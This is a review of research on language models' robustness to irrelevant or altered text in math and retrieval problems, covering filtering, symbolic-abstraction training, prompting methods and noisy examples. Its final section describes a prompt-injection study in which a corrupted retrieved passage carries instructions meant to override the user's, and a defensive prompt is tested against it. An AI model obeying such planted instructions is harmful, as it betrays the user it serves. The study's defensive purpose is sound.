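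Unlike GSM-IC, this study includes direct prompting, so it can show whether CoT reduces the damage from irrelevant text. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less robust with CoT by all four measures of damage. The 16k version was less robust with CoT by three of the four, but its relative drop was smaller with CoT (29%) than with direct prompting (37%). These models failed most of the original problems with direct prompting, so the added sentence could make few correct answers wrong. CoT was still far more accurate than direct prompting in every condition.

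A filter can also delete a fact that the solver needs. If it removed the sentence saying that Claire will turn 20 in two years, the rewritten problem would have no solution. A model told only to ignore irrelevant text can still go back to that sentence. In the GSMIR tests, where every problem contained an added irrelevant sentence, the first stage marked something else as irrelevant in only 2.2% of cases. Jiang and colleagues do not report how filtering affects accuracy on clean problems, where anything the filter removes is part of the original. Filtering also adds two steps before the model starts to solve the problem.

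In another 18.9% of cases, the model decided that nothing was irrelevant. The paper argues that these missed sentences were often harmless, because the model still solved 45% to 57% of the problems where it failed to identify the added sentence. But without a filter, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 50% to 57% of all the altered problems with the same three types of prompt, so the missed sentences were probably about as harmful as the others. The study tested only one added sentence at a time, so it does not show how well filtering works on a long document with many irrelevant passages.

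### Training a model to reason with symbols

A model that writes a general solution before it uses the numbers should be less affected when those numbers change. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, train models to do this in four steps. Applied to the problem about Jessica and Claire, the steps would be:

1. **Recognise the conditions.** Another language model replaces each number with a symbol and records its value. The problem now says that Jessica is in0 years older than Claire and that Claire will turn in1 in in2 years, where in0 = 6, in1 = 20 and in2 = 2.
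2. **Reason with the symbols.** The trained model lists the smaller questions it has to answer, which are Claire's age now and then Jessica's. It answers each in words, quoting the conditions it needs, and writes the equations in1 − in2 = out0 and out0 + in0 = out1.
3. **Retrieve the abstraction.** A simple script extracts the two equations from the text.
4. **Compute the answer.** An equation solver puts in the recorded values and gets 24.

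The equations stay the same if the ages change. If the problem also includes a sentence about Claire's father, the numbers in it should get symbols too, and the model has to leave them out of its equations.

To teach the second step, the researchers had a language model rewrite GSM8K's training solutions in this form. They kept the 6,386 whose equations gave the correct answer. The models first learned to imitate these solutions, then practised with reinforcement learning. A correct final answer earned a reward of 2.5. A second reward measured how close the model's equations were to the reference equations:

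reward = 1.5 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer version)

The edit distance here counts symbols and operators, not characters. The two equations above and the separator between them contain 11 in total. A model that wrote a minus sign instead of the plus sign would get Jessica's age wrong and receive no reward for the answer, but it would still receive 1.5 × (1 − 1/11) = 1.36 because its equations were nearly right.

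Gao and colleagues tested Mathstral-7B and models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest model and the strongest one on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K test problems. "CoT training" means the same kind of training on ordinary written solutions. The last two rows for each model show results with part of the method left out.

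| Model | Method | Original | Changed numbers | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | CoT prompting | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| | CoT training | 38.0% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| | AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| | AbstRaL without outside tools | 46.1% | 46.0% | 35.6% |
| | AbstRaL without planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | CoT prompting | 91.8% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
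| | CoT training | 93.4% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| | AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| | AbstRaL without outside tools | 88.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| | AbstRaL without planning | 88.6% | 88.4% | 66.8% |

With AbstRaL, changing the numbers had almost no effect on either model. The equation solver was not the main reason, since accuracy fell by less than 1 point in each column when the trained model had to recognise the conditions, extract the equations and do the arithmetic itself. Using a weaker model to rewrite the training solutions also gave similar results, so the improvement does not seem to depend on copying a stronger model's skill.

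Planning which facts to use seems to protect against distractors, while writing symbols seems to protect against changed numbers. In the version without planning, the model still wrote symbolic equations but did not first list the smaller questions or quote the conditions it needed for each. The 7B model did almost as well as before with changed numbers, but its accuracy with distractors fell to 66.8%, well below ordinary CoT prompting. The training solutions came from ordinary GSM8K problems, so the models did not need training on added distractors to resist them.

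Distractors lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 6.9 points after AbstRaL training and by 11.9 points after CoT training. But the AbstRaL model started 4.2 points lower, so its advantage on problems with distractors was only 0.8 points (82.3% versus 81.5%), which is within sampling error.

Memorisation may explain part of AbstRaL's lower starting score on clean prompts. On 100 original GSM8K problems, this model scored 91% with AbstRaL and 96% after CoT training. On versions with different names and numbers but still no distractors, it scored 90.2% with AbstRaL and 88.1% after CoT training. Gao and colleagues suggest that the CoT methods benefited from the model having seen the published problems during training. However, some of AbstRaL's errors were real misreadings. In one case, the model took "go up to" to mean "go up by" and added an unnecessary step.

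AbstRaL's benefits partly carried over to other tasks. On BBH, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 54.8%. Most of its gains on other benchmarks were under 2 points. These gains don't show that the model is more robust to altered wording. On rephrased problems, which test this more directly, the 7B model was about as accurate with AbstRaL as with CoT prompting.

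### Getting a similar effect from a prompt

A prompt can change a model's reasoning steps without any training. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes QuaSAR, a method that uses a single prompt to make the model pick out the relevant quantities and relations, restate the problem in a mixture of symbols and ordinary language, explain the solution step by step, and give an answer in a fixed format. QuaSAR needs no equation solver, and because it doesn't require a complete translation into formal language, it also works on questions that would be hard to write as equations.

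With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 2 to 7 points higher than with CoT on all seven clean benchmarks. On problems altered as in GSM-Symbolic, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.3% with QuaSAR and from 95.5% to 90.8% with CoT, so QuaSAR was more robust by all four measures of damage. When the researchers shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, accuracy with QuaSAR stayed at 90.3%, while accuracy with CoT fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match its scores, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

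A prompt that helps a large model can lower a small model's accuracy on clean problems. Smaller models often failed to follow the QuaSAR procedure, and Qwen2-7B did worse with it than with CoT on six of the seven benchmarks. After training on QuaSAR solutions written by GPT-4o, Qwen2-7B did better on six of seven than after training on CoT solutions.

Ranaldi and colleagues did not add irrelevant text to any problems. The closest evidence is from SVAMP, where some problems already contain distractors. GPT-4o's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 90.3% with CoT to 97.0% with their method, but Llama-3-70B's rose by only 0.3 points. These scores combine problems with and without distractors.

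### Why chosen abstraction can help when imposed abstraction hurts

Replacing familiar words often lowers accuracy, but a model using AbstRaL can do better by replacing parts of a problem with symbols because it still reads about Jessica, Claire and their ages. It can use its knowledge that people age one year per year to write the equations, and the names and ages stop mattering only after that. A model given the problem about Vorn's dasp has to work out those relations without help from familiar words.

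The symbols are also easier to handle than the random strings in Dettki and colleagues' prompts. Labels such as in0 and out1 are short, resemble ordinary variable names and stand only for numbers, while the random strings are longer and replace the causes and effects themselves.

Even so, models seem to need ordinary language around the symbols. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7B model to write only the equations, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 89.2% to 70.7%, although the questions still contained ordinary words. Two earlier methods trained models to reason in abstract terms without reinforcement learning. With the same 7B model, they reached only about 78%, well below CoT prompting. Training a model to reason abstractly can therefore also reduce accuracy if the model does not learn to do it well.

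These methods might help less with problems written in random strings, which lack the familiar content that could guide the model's equations. Symbols and planning might still help the model keep track of the steps, but only a test on such problems could show this.

### Using altered worked examples

Another remedy changes the worked examples rather than the reasoning procedure. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, altered problems in four ways. In a problem where Elsa has 5 cars and Anna has 2 more, they might misspell words, replace "cars" with "vehicles", repeat the sentence about Elsa, or state the intermediate result that Anna has 7 cars. They then gave the model eight worked examples and made the same kind of change to none, some or all of them as to the test problem.

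On GSM8K, altering all eight examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the altered problems by 1.1 to 11.4 points, with an average of 3.5, for every type of alteration except typos, where it did not help. In an earlier experiment with one unaltered example or none, synonyms had lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points and repetition by about 5 or 6, so a typical gain would make up for only part of such losses. Results for two Llama 2 models were mostly similar in direction. Zheng and Saparov left irrelevant sentences to later work, but including one in a worked example had helped on GSM-IC.

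The method takes little effort, but the user has to know what kind of change to expect. The researchers matched the examples to the test problems, so the results don't show whether examples with synonyms would help on problems with repeated sentences. The results also don't show whether altered examples lower accuracy on clean problems.

The examples must also remain correct. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) asked models to infer a rule about lists from eight examples, and corrupting even one of them lowered performance substantially. Telling the model to expect noisy examples reduced the damage but did not remove it. A corrupted example gives the model false evidence about the rule, unlike a misspelt problem with the right solution, which shows the model what to do despite the typo.

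### Checking references before answering

Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, studied questions that come with several retrieved passages. Their prompt numbers the passages and includes worked examples that identify the relevant passages, then the most reliable of those, before giving the answer. The prompt defines a reliable passage as one that most of the others support.

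Researchers compared a defensive prompt with a standard one on 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 questions from each of two datasets. Each question came with ten passages, and they corrupted the last one. Some corrupted passages contained instructions meant to override the user's, and others contained false information that supported a wrong answer. On one dataset, the inserted instructions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 60% to 3% with the standard prompt, but only from 63% to 50% with the defensive prompt. Across all the models and both datasets, the defensive prompt raised accuracy by an average of 25 points when the passage contained instructions and 12 points when it contained false information.

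The uncorrupted prompts are a better test of ordinary irrelevant text than either attack, since ten passages from a web search will usually include some that don't help. On these prompts, the defensive prompt raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, which suggests that it does little harm to clean prompts but also does little about ordinary irrelevant passages. The change for individual models ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 10, which is not surprising with only 100 questions in each test.

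Wang and colleagues compared their method with a standard prompt that asked for an answer without written reasoning, but not with ordinary CoT. Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing any reasoning at all rather than from checking the passages. The reliability rule also depends on the majority of passages being right, which they usually will be when only one in ten is false. If most of the passages repeat the same mistake, following the rule means accepting it.
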